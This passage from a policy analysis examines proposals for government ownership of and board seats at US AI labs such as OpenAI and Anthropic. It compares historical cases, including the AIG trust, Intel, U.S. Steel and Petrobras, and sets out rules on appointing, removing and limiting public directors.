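The Act's separation rules could force changes sooner. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to stop sharing directors with "any entity that is not an applicable AI company". Most of OpenAI's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, and they would have to give up one of the two seats unless the Foundation counted as an AI company. Two OpenAI directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would also have to choose between OpenAI's board and the banks they run. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, would face the same choice at Anthropic. The rule also covers officers, and the Act does not define "entity". If the term includes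 government departments, the rule might bar a senior official from serving as a fund director.

### Four fund directors on a board of eight

Suppose the fund and the other owners each chose four directors on a board of eight. If the fund's four voted together, they could block any proposal, because a proposal normally fails on a tie. They would need one other director's vote to pass a proposal of their own.

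If each of the other four directors were equally likely to vote either way, all four would refuse 1 time in 16, so the fund's directors would succeed about 94% of the time. They would succeed less often if the other directors were hostile, but their power to block does not depend on how the others vote.

| Chance that each of the other four directors agrees | Fund's proposal passes | Fund can block a proposal |
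|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | Always |
| 50% | 94% | Always |
| 20% | 59% | Always |
| 10% | 34% | Always |
| 0% | 0% | Always |

Unlike a lone government-appointed director, the fund's four directors could stop a chief executive and three allies from approving a budget, issuing stock or setting the chief executive's pay. They could demand something else in return for their consent, as a president could with the vetoes at U.S. Steel.

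The fund's directors would have less control over decisions that managers make without the board. Engineers could keep training a model under a budget that the board had already approved, and a deadlocked board could not fire the chief executive who ordered the training. A tie-breaking rule could also remove the fund's veto. If the chief executive broke ties, as Anthropic's did until at least early October 2026, the company's four directors would win every four-to-four vote in which they voted together.

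The calculation assumes that the fund's directors always vote together. The same commission would choose them and they would have the same five goals, but "worker welfare" and "financial solvency" can conflict, and the directors might well disagree. They would be more likely to vote together if a president could dismiss the commissioners. Four of the seven commissioners could direct the fund's votes at every company it covered, so a president would need the loyalty of only four people.

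### OpenAI's offer and Trump's "partnership"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately suggested a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced his plan, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company first raised the idea with the White House more than a year before it became public, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces.

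Trump endorsed the general idea on June 5. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. He said some of his and Sanders's views on economics "aren't that far apart", but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted a large difference, since Trump was discussing voluntary stakes while Sanders wanted a compulsory tax. Later that month, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026), Trump argued that a stake would make the public rich.

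On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed a 5% government stake. Under the plan, each leading US lab would put that share of its equity into one government vehicle (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*, 2026). The plan was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so its 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion.

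None of these accounts mentions voting rights or board seats for the government in OpenAI's offer. Their absence fits OpenAI's stated aim of sharing money, but it is weak evidence about what a final deal would have contained. The talks were "very preliminary", according to a person familiar with them quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Ordinary shares in OpenAI would not have let the government appoint a director unless the Foundation agreed.

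A stake without votes could still affect how the government treats a lab. The White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios observed that owning shares in the company would give the government a financial interest in that decision. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the offer was a "political move" to win the administration's favor. Ethan Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit.

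Anthropic has supported sharing AI's gains but does not seem to have offered stock. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites an early July Reuters report that the company had not discussed a government stake with the White House. Anthropic's suggestions include investment accounts for the public, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Sanders's bill also quotes Anthropic as proposing a national fund that would "shape the sector's behavior", which implies some influence over companies as well as income from them. The bill's quotation from OpenAI mentions only a financial stake for citizens.

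By early December there seemed to be no public report that OpenAI's talks had advanced since July. Any deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress, unlike the government's stake in Intel, which relied on an existing law.

### Sanders's case for public control

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the public's books, art, code and conversations, so the public should own part of the result. In a separate argument about control, he objects that a handful of very rich people are making decisions that will affect everyone, "with no democratic input", and says the public needs the power to slow AI down.

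The proposal suits that last aim fairly well, because directors who hold half the seats on a board can block decisions much more easily than they can push them through. It would also be more open than a private request, such as the one to pause cryptography research, because the commission would have to publish its shareholder votes.

Under the Act, voters would influence the labs only through the president and two congressional leaders, who could all belong to one party. The Act would give both the public and whoever was in power more control over the companies.

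### Pressure on what models say

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries most about political influence on chatbots' answers. In its *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer warns that ownership would give politicians "more leverage to directly or indirectly influence what AI models produce".

Its evidence comes from other industries. In 2015 France's economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise the state's stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. Because a law doubled long-term shareholders' votes, that stake was enough to defeat a proposal from Renault's board to keep one vote per share, according to an R Street Institute essay on state shareholdings. At Airbus, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs, and the chief executive called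 political interference "a poison".

These cases show that governments use their shares for political ends, and that a stake well below half can be enough. They are weaker evidence that a government would influence what a chatbot says. The Renault dispute was about control of the company, not its cars, and R Street accepts that Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing. Sanders's bill does not stop a fund director from raising the subject of a chatbot's political opinions. Sanders could reply that none of his five goals concerns such opinions, but "public safety" could cover a good deal of political speech.

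### The state as owner, regulator and customer

Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute think the government should not own companies that it also regulates. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), they argue that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, that a procurement office might favor a lab the government partly owned, and that a president could describe political pressure as care for the public's investment. They also ask whether a stake could help officials get user data they could not otherwise obtain.

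Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks made a similar objection to Sanders's plan, warning that it would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion" already under way. Sacks had served an administration with stakes in roughly 20 companies.

A government stake would add to the executive's existing powers over AI labs and remove none of them. The objection therefore still holds if supporters of public ownership reply that the executive already influences labs as regulator and customer, and that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic without owning any of it. Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that a deal is really voluntary when the company depends on the government for contracts and approvals. OpenAI, for example, made its offer while the government was holding back one of the company's models.

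Their colleague Ilya Somin, a law professor, considers Sanders's tax unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and Somin calls the seizure of half a company's stock "a pretty obvious case of confiscation". The government would answer that the Constitution gives Congress broad power to tax. It might add that shareholders would keep their existing shares, although those shares would be worth about half as much. There seems to be no close precedent for a tax that takes voting power as well as money.

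### One owner on every board

The American Action Forum fears that companies with a common owner would stop competing. US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The commission could obey that rule by appointing different directors to each lab's board, but they would all have the same instructions.

The Act forbids the commission to use its rights at competing companies in a way that coordinates their behavior. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every fund director has the same goals. The ban applies to the commission's use of its rights and does not mention what its directors say or vote for in board meetings.

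A common owner would matter even more if a president wanted to misuse AI, because the president's opponents could no longer count on getting AI from a competing lab. The fund would have directors at all the large US labs, so a president who controlled the commission could try to make all those labs refuse the same customer. Foreign models and models whose weights people had already downloaded would still be available.

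### Publicly built AI as an alternative

Sanders and Schneier share the senator's worry about concentrated power but expect public ownership to concentrate it further. They think a government that profits from AI companies will want to protect them, and may weaken regulation or ignore harm to workers. They argue that the Norwegian state fund's large stakes in oil companies have made Norway slower to act on climate change instead of making the companies greener.

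The senator's bill might well create that incentive. It authorizes yearly payments equal to 5% of the fund's value, less costs, without requiring the fund to sell its shares. Half of OpenAI at its March valuation would be worth $426 billion, so 5% would be about $21 billion a year. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to a report by The Information that Lichtenberg cites. The cash would have to come from dividends, other companies or share sales. A commission that had promised every American $1,000 a year would find it hard to vote for a long delay to a profitable model.

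Sanders and Schneier would raise the money through ordinary taxes, such as one on data centers' energy use. They want public institutions to influence the industry by building their own models, which private labs would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that university researchers trained on public computers with properly licensed data.

A public model would give people an alternative if private labs served a president's interests. But the two writers concede that Apertus, the Swiss public model, does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A public model also would not give the public any say over what those companies release. And if a federal agency ran the model, the president might have more control over it than over a lab with four private directors. Apertus avoids some of this risk because universities did much of the work on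 it.

### The bills in December 2026

By December Sanders was concentrating on a different bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in September. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. A president can normally fire the heads of federal departments, so the bill could give a president more direct control over releases than board seats would.

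The superintelligence bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). If the ownership bill does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will also expire, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control both chambers in January. If the ownership bill somehow became law in 2027, their leaders would write the lists from which Trump would have to choose commissioners. Sanders is set to chair the committee that the majority leader must consult about the labor seat. Trump would therefore find it hard to fill the commission with loyalists. A later president whose party held both chambers would not have that difficulty, because allies would write the lists and confirm the nominees.

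## Appointment, removal and tenure rules compared

Senator Sanders's ownership bill would restrain a president mainly when another party controlled Congress. Other rules might work regardless of which party controls Congress, and governments have tried several of them at the companies already described. Two other US arrangements separated the government's investment from its voting power. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) gave three outside trustees control of the government's shares in the insurer AIG. In 2025 the government bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel without taking a board seat.

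| Case | Who appoints | Who removes | Term | Seats | Veto | What the executive obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank, 1816–1836 | President, with Senate consent | President, at will | One year | 5 of 25 | None | Evidence that Jackson used against the bank |
| Anglo-Persian Oil (later BP), from 1914 | Treasury | Presumably the Treasury | Not known | 2 | All board decisions, but a letter confined it to general policy | Little; BP resisted Heath in 1973 |
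| Petrobras | The state, as main voting shareholder | The state, at will | Up to two years, renewable three times | 6 of 11 in 2026 | None, but a majority of votes | New chief executives under two presidents |
| ByteDance's main Chinese unit, from 2021 | State-backed investor | Not known | Not known | 1 of 3 | Choice of chief censor | Not known |
| U.S. Steel, from 2025 | President | President, at will | None fixed | 1 | Ten kinds of decision, through a separate official | A plant stayed open, before the director took the seat |
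| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | President, with Senate consent | Disputed | Six years | All | None | Three directors resisted dismissal until Congress cut the funding |
| AIG trust, 2009–2011 | New York Fed, after consulting the Treasury | The other trustees, or the New York Fed for misconduct | None fixed | 3 trustees, none of them directors | None | No known order on how to vote |
| Intel, from 2025 | No one | No one | None | 0 | None | A 9.9% stake, with its votes pledged to the board |
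| Sanders's AI fund (proposed) | A seven-member commission | The commission, with some other shareholders | None stated | About half, possibly all | Deadlock, with half the seats | Not enacted |

The executive got the most from its directors at Petrobras, U.S. Steel and the Second Bank, where it could dismiss them at will. But British ministers could presumably do the same at Anglo-Persian and rarely asked for anything. The table also lacks the most useful case, a voting company director whom the executive clearly could not dismiss. The public broadcasting directors came closest, but their dispute ended before an appeals court ruled. The argument for protecting a public director is therefore untested and relies on how people behave when they fear for their jobs.

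### Choosing the director

Requiring Senate consent makes candidates answer questions in public and lets senators reject a crony, but it does little when the president's party holds the Senate. A president can also fill some posts temporarily without consent while the Senate is in recess, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a break of less than ten days is normally too short. US law allows a consent requirement, and Congress imposed one for both the Second Bank and the public broadcasting corporation. The requirement can do harm when directors seek another term. Senators refused to reconfirm Jackson's four directors to punish them for their reports. Limiting directors to a single term would remove that threat.

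A list of names from both parties narrows the president's choice further. Under the U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill, the president would have 30 days after receiving a list to nominate someone, but would face no penalty for missing the deadline. The bill also reserves one seat each for people with experience in managing public funds, in AI and in privacy. Those requirements are harder to evade than the bill's cap on members from one party, which does not count independents.

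The Constitution limits how far a list can restrict the president's choice. In *Myers*, the postmaster case, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office, but not ones so narrow that Congress has in effect picked the officer. A list of one name would probably fail that test. Lists also don't protect appointees from removal. Leaders of both parties in Congress recommend candidates for the Election Assistance Commission, but Trump still emptied the commission.

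Congress cannot bypass the president by appointing federal officers itself. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Congressional leaders chose four of its six voting members and the president chose two. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be appointed in one of the ways the Constitution lists. The president nominates senior officers, and the Senate must consent. Congress may let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint lower-ranking officers. Congress's own appointees could gather information for it but could not enforce the law.

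A director who only votes on a lab's own business is probably not an officer, so *Buckley* might let congressional leaders choose one. They would be unwise to choose a fellow member of Congress, because in 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members who could veto decisions by the authority that ran Washington's airports, even though they nominally served as individuals.

An independent body could nominate directors instead. The legal scholar Christopher Stone made the best-known US proposal for public directors in his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*. He wanted a federal commission to nominate public directors for the largest companies, with more of them at bigger companies. Under his proposal, a court could also appoint a special public director to a company that kept breaking the law, to deal with that problem alone. Such a rule might have let a court put a security expert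 on OpenAI's board if the company's models had kept breaking into other firms' systems.

The Nation's *To Guarantee Corporate Responsibility, Open the Boardroom Door* proposes a later version. The US Securities and Exchange Commission would license public directors by examination and assign one to every large listed company. Each would serve three years on a board before moving to another. A levy on all companies, perhaps 0.1% of revenue, would fund their pay, so no director would depend on one company's goodwill. They would report likely lawbreaking to regulators and oversee the disclosure of political spending. Jackson's directors had also examined political spending, after he asked about the bank's expenses.

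The weakness of both plans is that a federal commission chooses the directors. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss its members and replace them with people who will assign friendlier directors. The SEC could also discipline and "disbar" the directors, which would give the president a way to remove them.

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors is the exception, because the Supreme Court still protects its members from removal at will. The Board already appoints company directors of a kind. It chooses three of the nine directors at each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, and private member banks elect the other six (Hackley 1970, *Should Requirements with Respect to the Selection of Reserve Bank Directors Be Changed*). But the Court tied its protection to monetary policy, which is unrelated to choosing directors for AI labs.

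It would be safer for a body outside the federal government to choose the director. A lab could, for example, give a scientific academy a special share with the right to elect one director. The president would have no legal say in the choice, though officials could still threaten the academy's research grants.

### Who can end a director's term early

The corporate governance scholar Elson (2017) describes a government-appointed director as "caught in a precarious position". The director owes loyalty to the company but was appointed by an official. How precarious the position is depends largely on who can remove the director.

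A president can try to get around a for-cause rule by finding an accusation to cite as cause, as Trump did with Lisa Cook, or by threatening another job the director holds. Barring directors from any other government post would deal with the second problem. Congress could probably give for-cause protection to a director who had only an ordinary vote, but not to one who enforced federal rules inside the lab.

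Who holds the special share may matter more than how the rule is worded. Under Delaware law, when one class of stock elects a director, the holders of that class can normally remove the director without cause. If a department held the share, its secretary could therefore dismiss the director unless the board had staggered terms or a statute prevented it. If independent trustees held the share, an official would have to persuade them to remove the director.

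Congress has tried taking the power to remove directors away from the executive altogether. A 1933 law, the U.S. Code's *Title 15, §77cc*, provides for a corporation to protect Americans who had bought foreign bonds. The Federal Trade Commission would appoint its six directors for six-year terms, and only two-thirds of the board could remove one, at a special meeting with seven days' notice and a chance for the director to reply. The corporation never came into being, so nobody tested the rule. Congress took the opposite approach with a federal telephone bank. According to the U.S. Code's *Board of directors*, the president appointed seven of the bank's 13 directors and could dismiss them at will. Five of the seven had to work for the Department of Agriculture, so they depended on the executive for both their jobs and their board seats.

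Giving the removal power to the board protects a director from dismissal by the president but not by the company. On a board of seven, two-thirds of the other six directors is four votes, so a chief executive with three allies could expel a director who asked awkward questions about safety. A president could also put pressure on the same four people. Delaware law does not let directors remove one another, so a lab incorporated there would need a federal statute to copy the 1933 rule.

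A court is a better judge of misconduct. Delaware's Court of Chancery can already remove a director who has committed a felony connected with the job, or whom a court has found disloyal to the company. The company or a shareholder has to ask for the removal, and the case takes time. The delay makes it harder for a president to force a director out quickly, but it would also let a director who is selling the lab's secrets stay on the board, so the court would need power to suspend a director quickly on strong evidence.

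A rule that nobody can remove a director before the term ends would best protect directors from a president, but it would also protect corrupt or incapable ones. It could not bind Delaware shareholders, who can remove a director for cause whatever the charter says. After *Slaughter*, the rule would be plainly unconstitutional for a federal officer who exercised executive power.

### Terms, empty seats and later jobs

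A long single term removes the hope of reappointment. Staggering the terms, so that they end in different years, limits how many seats one president can fill. If terms last *T* years and end at even intervals, a president who serves eight years fills 8/*T* of the seats, so terms must last more than 16 years to keep a two-term president from choosing a majority.

Few US bodies meet that standard. Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms, staggered so that one ends every two years. A two-term president can therefore expect to fill four of the seven seats even if nobody leaves early, and may fill more if some governors do. Delaware law lets a special class of stock elect directors for any term the charter states, so a long term for a public director would need no new legislation.

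A president can also weaken a board by not nominating anyone. The usual remedy is a holdover rule, which keeps a member in place until a successor takes office. Members of the Federal Election Commission have served for years past the end of their terms under such a rule. But the president can name a replacement for a holdover member at any time, which gives that member a new reason to please the president. Limiting the holdover to a year and then letting a court fill the seat would be better.

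Bans on later jobs can limit how directors are rewarded after they leave. Sanders's bill would keep former commissioners out of AI companies for five years, but it would not stop a president from promising a commissioner an ambassadorship. Congress could add a similar ban on government jobs, although such bans are easy to waive. Federal law makes retired generals wait several years before they can become defense secretary, and Congress has made exceptions for George Marshall, James Mattis and Lloyd Austin. A ban also cannot cover every favor, such as a contract for the former director's law firm.

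### Limits on what the director can do

Rules can also make the seat less useful to a president, whoever sits in it.

| Limit | What it prevents | How officials could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer status | Steering the board with a vote | Ask the observer for information |
| Closed list of subjects | Interference in unrelated business | Describe a demand as one of the listed subjects |
| Recusal on political content and elections | Votes on a chatbot's political answers or on which campaigns may use it | Call the question one of safety or accuracy |
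| No passing on of user data | Reports on what people have asked a chatbot | Press managers for the data directly |
| Publication of every government instruction | Secret orders | Drop hints, or classify the instruction |
| Quorum | Control by a few remaining loyalists | Empty enough seats to stop all action |
| Supermajority | Action by one party alone | Recruit a nominal opponent |

A lab could write the limits on the director into its charter or its agreement with the government, and Delaware law does not seem to forbid them. The quorum and supermajority rules would mostly apply to the public body that chooses the director.

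Observer status is a weak limit because it removes the vote, which gives little power, and leaves access to information, which is what Jackson found useful. A closed list of subjects is a stronger limit if it is really closed. The Bradbury letter's "such as" let ministers add subjects, and the U.S. Steel clause on trade recommendations gives officials a way to issue instructions.

Recusal works only if someone other than the recused director decides when it applies. A public director who wanted to discuss a chatbot's answers about a candidate could avoid recusal by calling them a matter of public safety, so the lab's independent directors should make that decision. A recused director would also have to leave the room and not receive the papers. Sanders's bill has a recusal rule, but it covers only decisions about a commissioner's former employer.

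A ban on sharing user data is easiest to enforce if the director never sees any, and boards seldom need individual users' records. Federal law already limits when email and cloud companies can give the government people's messages without legal process, but courts have not settled how far that protection covers chatbot conversations.

Requiring publication of instructions to directors would probably be the most effective safeguard, because Heath gave up when BP's chairman asked for written instructions. The rule could deny a legal defense to directors who follow unpublished instructions, so that a director who acted on a private phone call would bear the risk alone. Some instructions will need to be secret, such as one about a flaw in a military system. The lab could send copies of those to both parties' leaders on the congressional intelligence committees and publish them later. However,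 a president who had chosen a loyal director might never need to give an instruction.

The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules as ways for Congress to limit presidential control now that for-cause protection has mostly gone. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A quorum rule would also let the Senate stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. On a commission split four to three between the parties, requiring five votes would force the majority to win over at least one member of the other party. These rules may cause a commission to act slowly or not at all, and that may be enough for a president who wants a public director to stay quiet.

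### The trustees who voted the government's AIG shares

The New York Fed lent AIG $85 billion in September 2008 to keep it out of bankruptcy (Lawson 2021). In return, the government received stock with almost 80% of the shareholder votes, which made it AIG's main owner as well as its lender. The Federal Reserve also supervised banks that did business with AIG. The AIG Credit Facility Trust told Congress in 2009 that officials had put the shares in a trust because they were worried about such conflicts of interest.

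The trustees were Jill Considine, Chester Feldberg and Douglas Foshee, who had all run large companies or financial institutions. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) set their pay at $100,000 a year each and gave them "absolute discretion and control" over the shares, subject to the agreement's terms. They decided by majority. If only two were available and they disagreed, they had to follow the recommendation of AIG's independent directors.

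Several rules limited the trustees' ties to the government and to AIG. They could not work for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, and neither could their parents, spouses or children. They could not join AIG's board or elect anyone to it who had been a senior official at the New York Fed or the Treasury within the previous year. A similar one-year rule covering the Commerce Department would have kept David Shapiro off the board of U.S. Steel.

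Removal was also difficult. The other two trustees could remove a colleague if they agreed that doing so was best for the trust. The New York Fed could disqualify a trustee who faced serious criminal charges, had proved untrustworthy or was "derelict" in the job. It could not dismiss a trustee over a vote it disliked, although "derelict" is a broad term and the New York Fed decided what it meant. If a trustee resigned and no successor was ready 15 days before the departure, any trustee could ask a court to appoint one.

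The executive still kept some influence. The New York Fed chose new trustees after consulting the Treasury, and according to a New York Fed announcement, the Treasury recommended one of them, Langerman. The trustees needed the New York Fed's approval to sell shares. The agreement also required them to vote for certain changes to AIG's charter, one of which ranked the Treasury's directly held stock ahead of the trust's. The Federal Reserve Board could end the trust by withdrawing its authorization.

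The trust also did not shield AIG from pressure outside shareholder votes. In May 2009 testimony, the trustees acknowledged that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were involved in the company's pay policies, restructuring and risk controls. They described an "open, ongoing dialogue" with the New York Fed but said they used their own judgment, a claim outsiders could not easily check. The arrangement ended in January 2011, when the shares passed to the Treasury.

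The legal basis of the AIG trust was uncertain. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand AIG's stock as a condition of a loan. An appeals court threw out that ruling two years later because the shareholder who sued lacked standing. A trust for an AI lab would be legally safer if an act of Congress authorized it.

An AI trust would also have a harder job. Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009) told a House committee that they had to vote in the Treasury's best interests and with a view to maximizing the value of the stock, which anyone can track through the share price. Trustees at an AI lab would have vaguer aims, such as safety, so outsiders would struggle to tell an honest judgment from a political one.

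### Intel and the promise to vote with management

The Trump administration separated ownership from control at Intel by promising not to use its votes independently. On August 22, 2025, it turned $8.9 billion of grants and other funding into a 9.9% stake, without a board seat. Tierney explains in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025) that the government agreed to vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against all others, with a few exceptions.

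The government's promise to vote its shares with the board stops a president from using them to elect a loyal director, but it also protects the managers. If every shareholder voted, opponents of the board would need about 55% of the shares the government doesn't hold to win. At an AI lab, such a promise would strengthen the chief executive against everyone else, including investors who thought the lab was taking too many risks.

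The promise also does not end political influence. Two weeks before the deal, when the government had no votes in Intel, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. The government can also buy about 5% more of Intel at a fixed price if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This option makes such a sale less attractive even if no director opposes it.

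Tierney objects that taxpayers took the risk of an investment and got no say in return. The deal also cancelled conditions that would have let the government recover an earlier $2.2 billion grant if Intel broke its commitments. Tierney doubts that the law allowed the deal, because Congress had authorized grants and rejected an amendment from Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren to require equity. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration might declare the deal void. The lack of votes matters a good deal to a public that wants to restrain a company, though it may matter little to a president who wants to steer one.

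### European tests and the OECD's guidelines

European law has the most developed rules on golden shares. The European Court of Justice treats them as restrictions on investment, which a government must justify by a strong public interest, such as a secure energy supply. The restrictions may go no further than that interest requires. Investors must be able to find out the criteria for the government's decisions in advance, and a court must be able to review each decision.

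Two judgments of June 2002 show the difference these tests make. France required investors to get its approval before building up large holdings in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. The court rejected the rule because investors had no way to know when the government would refuse. Belgium's golden share in a gas pipeline company let a minister oppose the sale of key pipelines and certain management decisions. The court accepted it because the minister had to meet strict deadlines, give written reasons linked to energy policy, and defend them before a judge if the company objected.

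The court later applied similar reasoning to board seats. Germany's Volkswagen law let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each name two members of the carmaker's supervisory board as long as they owned any shares. In 2007 the court ruled against this right because it gave the two governments more influence than their investment normally would.

U.S. Steel's golden share would probably fail these tests because the company's charter sets no criteria for refusing consent and no deadline for an answer, and courts cannot review the president's security finding. A veto over an AI lab's releases could do better if its terms listed the dangers that justify a delay, such as a model that gives real help in making biological weapons, and treated silence after 30 days as consent. The lab could then go to court, but judges tend to defer to a president on national security, and 30 days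 would still be enough to push an October release past an election. A government could therefore satisfy the European tests, which protect investors, while doing little to protect voters.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, revised its guidelines on state-owned companies in 2024. It advises governments to set clear public goals for a company and leave operations to the board, to choose directors openly and on merit, and to keep ministers off boards. It also advises them to separate the office that owns shares from those that regulate the industry. A Commerce Department director at an AI lab would go against that last point, because the department also controls the export of models. The guidelines are not binding and mainly address companies that a state controls, so a government with one board seat could say they do not apply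 to it.

### One design and three presidents

Suppose Congress wanted two public directors on the board of a Delaware AI lab with nine directors. If they voted together and the other seven each voted at random, the pair would decide the outcome about 55% of the time. The design below combines several of the rules:

- Five arm's-length trustees (people who hold the government's votes and are legally free from officials' instructions) hold a special share that elects the two directors.
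- A scientific panel outside the government offers three names for each trustee's seat. The president picks one, and the Senate must consent.
- Trustees serve a single ten-year term, and one term ends every two years. The directors serve a single six-year term, and one term ends every three years.
- Only a court can remove a trustee or director early, for listed misconduct, and the person normally stays until the case ends.
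- Four of the five trustees must be present to act. A trustee may stay up to a year after a term ends, and then a court fills the seat from the panel's list. The court also fills a seat that has stood empty for 90 days after an early departure.
- The directors have ordinary votes, no veto over releases and no federal safety rules to enforce.

The design relies on courts not treating the trustees or directors as officers who carry out the law. That is fairly likely for the directors but less certain for the trustees, because the president appoints the trustees and they vote a government-owned share.

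In the first case, a president wants one of the directors gone four months before an election. The president has no power to dismiss the director and would have to prove misconduct in court, which would probably take longer than four months. If a court let the president dismiss trustees, firing two would leave three, too few to act, so the director would stay. The president could still frighten the director with a criminal investigation, which no tenure rule can prevent.

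Without a rule for vacancies, a president could deprive the trust of its quorum within one term by leaving seats empty, because two trustees' terms end in any four years. Letting trustees serve until they are replaced, with no time limit, would help, but some might still die or resign. If each trustee had a 3% chance of leaving early in any year, the trust would have about a 10% chance of losing its quorum within four years and a 30% chance within eight. Letting a court fill the seats would address that risk. The Constitution lets courts appoint lower-ranking officers, so this rule might be upheld even if the trustees counted as such officers.

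The design is weakest against a president who follows the rules. Over two terms, four of the five trustee seats would come open. Suppose one in four qualified candidates would do what the president wanted, and the president could tell which ones. The table gives the chance that at least three trustees end up loyal to the president, assuming the fifth trustee is not.

| How the president chooses trustees | Seats filled in eight years | Chance of a loyal majority |
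|---|---|---|
| Any qualified person, ten-year terms | 4 of 5 | 100% |
| One of three names from the panel, ten-year terms | 4 of 5 | 44% |
| The panel's only name, ten-year terms | 4 of 5 | 5% |
| Any qualified person, 20-year terms | 2 of 5 | 0% |

A list of three names reduces the danger by more than half, but the danger remains large. A single name would nearly eliminate it, but the panel would then choose the trustees, so a president who wanted control would try to capture the panel. Twenty-year terms work in theory, but few experts would still understand frontier AI 20 years after their appointment.

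The design does delay presidential control. The president could not fill a third seat before the fifth year, so would have to win a second election to get a loyal majority. That majority would then have to wait for the directors' terms to end, and would probably replace only one or two before the president left office. Even two new directors would need three other votes to pass anything.

### Directors who answer to no voter

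A director whom nobody can dismiss is protected from presidential pressure but is also unaccountable to the voters who elected the president. Chief Justice Roberts gave this lack of accountability as a reason for letting presidents fire commissioners, and it applies with some force to company boards. Two protected directors might block a policy that most voters wanted, and voters would have no way to remove them.

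The objection is especially awkward for people who want public directors for democratic reasons. Jones and Goldberg (1982), in *Governing the Large Corporation*, concede that such directors "may or may not" make companies behave better. They defend public directors mainly because companies' decisions affect society and so need some democratic legitimacy. A director who answers to a panel of scientists and a court provides less of that legitimacy than one whom an elected president can replace.

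However, directors can be held accountable in ways other than dismissal. The AIG trustees had to explain to a House committee whether they were protecting taxpayers' money, and Congress could have changed the law if it disliked the answers. Public directors could testify every year, publish their votes after a delay and face a court for misconduct. These methods are slower than dismissal and will not satisfy someone who thinks an elected president should be able to act at once.

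The importance of protecting a director from dismissal depends on the director's power. Two government-appointed directors with ordinary votes cannot impose anything on a lab without support from directors chosen by its private owners, so voters lose little if the president cannot dismiss those two. Protection would be much harder to justify for an official who could block the release of any model, because that person could withhold a technology that millions of people use without ever facing an election. The Supreme Court would almost certainly not allow such protection. A government that wants a veto over releases will therefore have to give it to someone the president can dismiss, and rely on published criteria, deadlines and judges to restrain its use.
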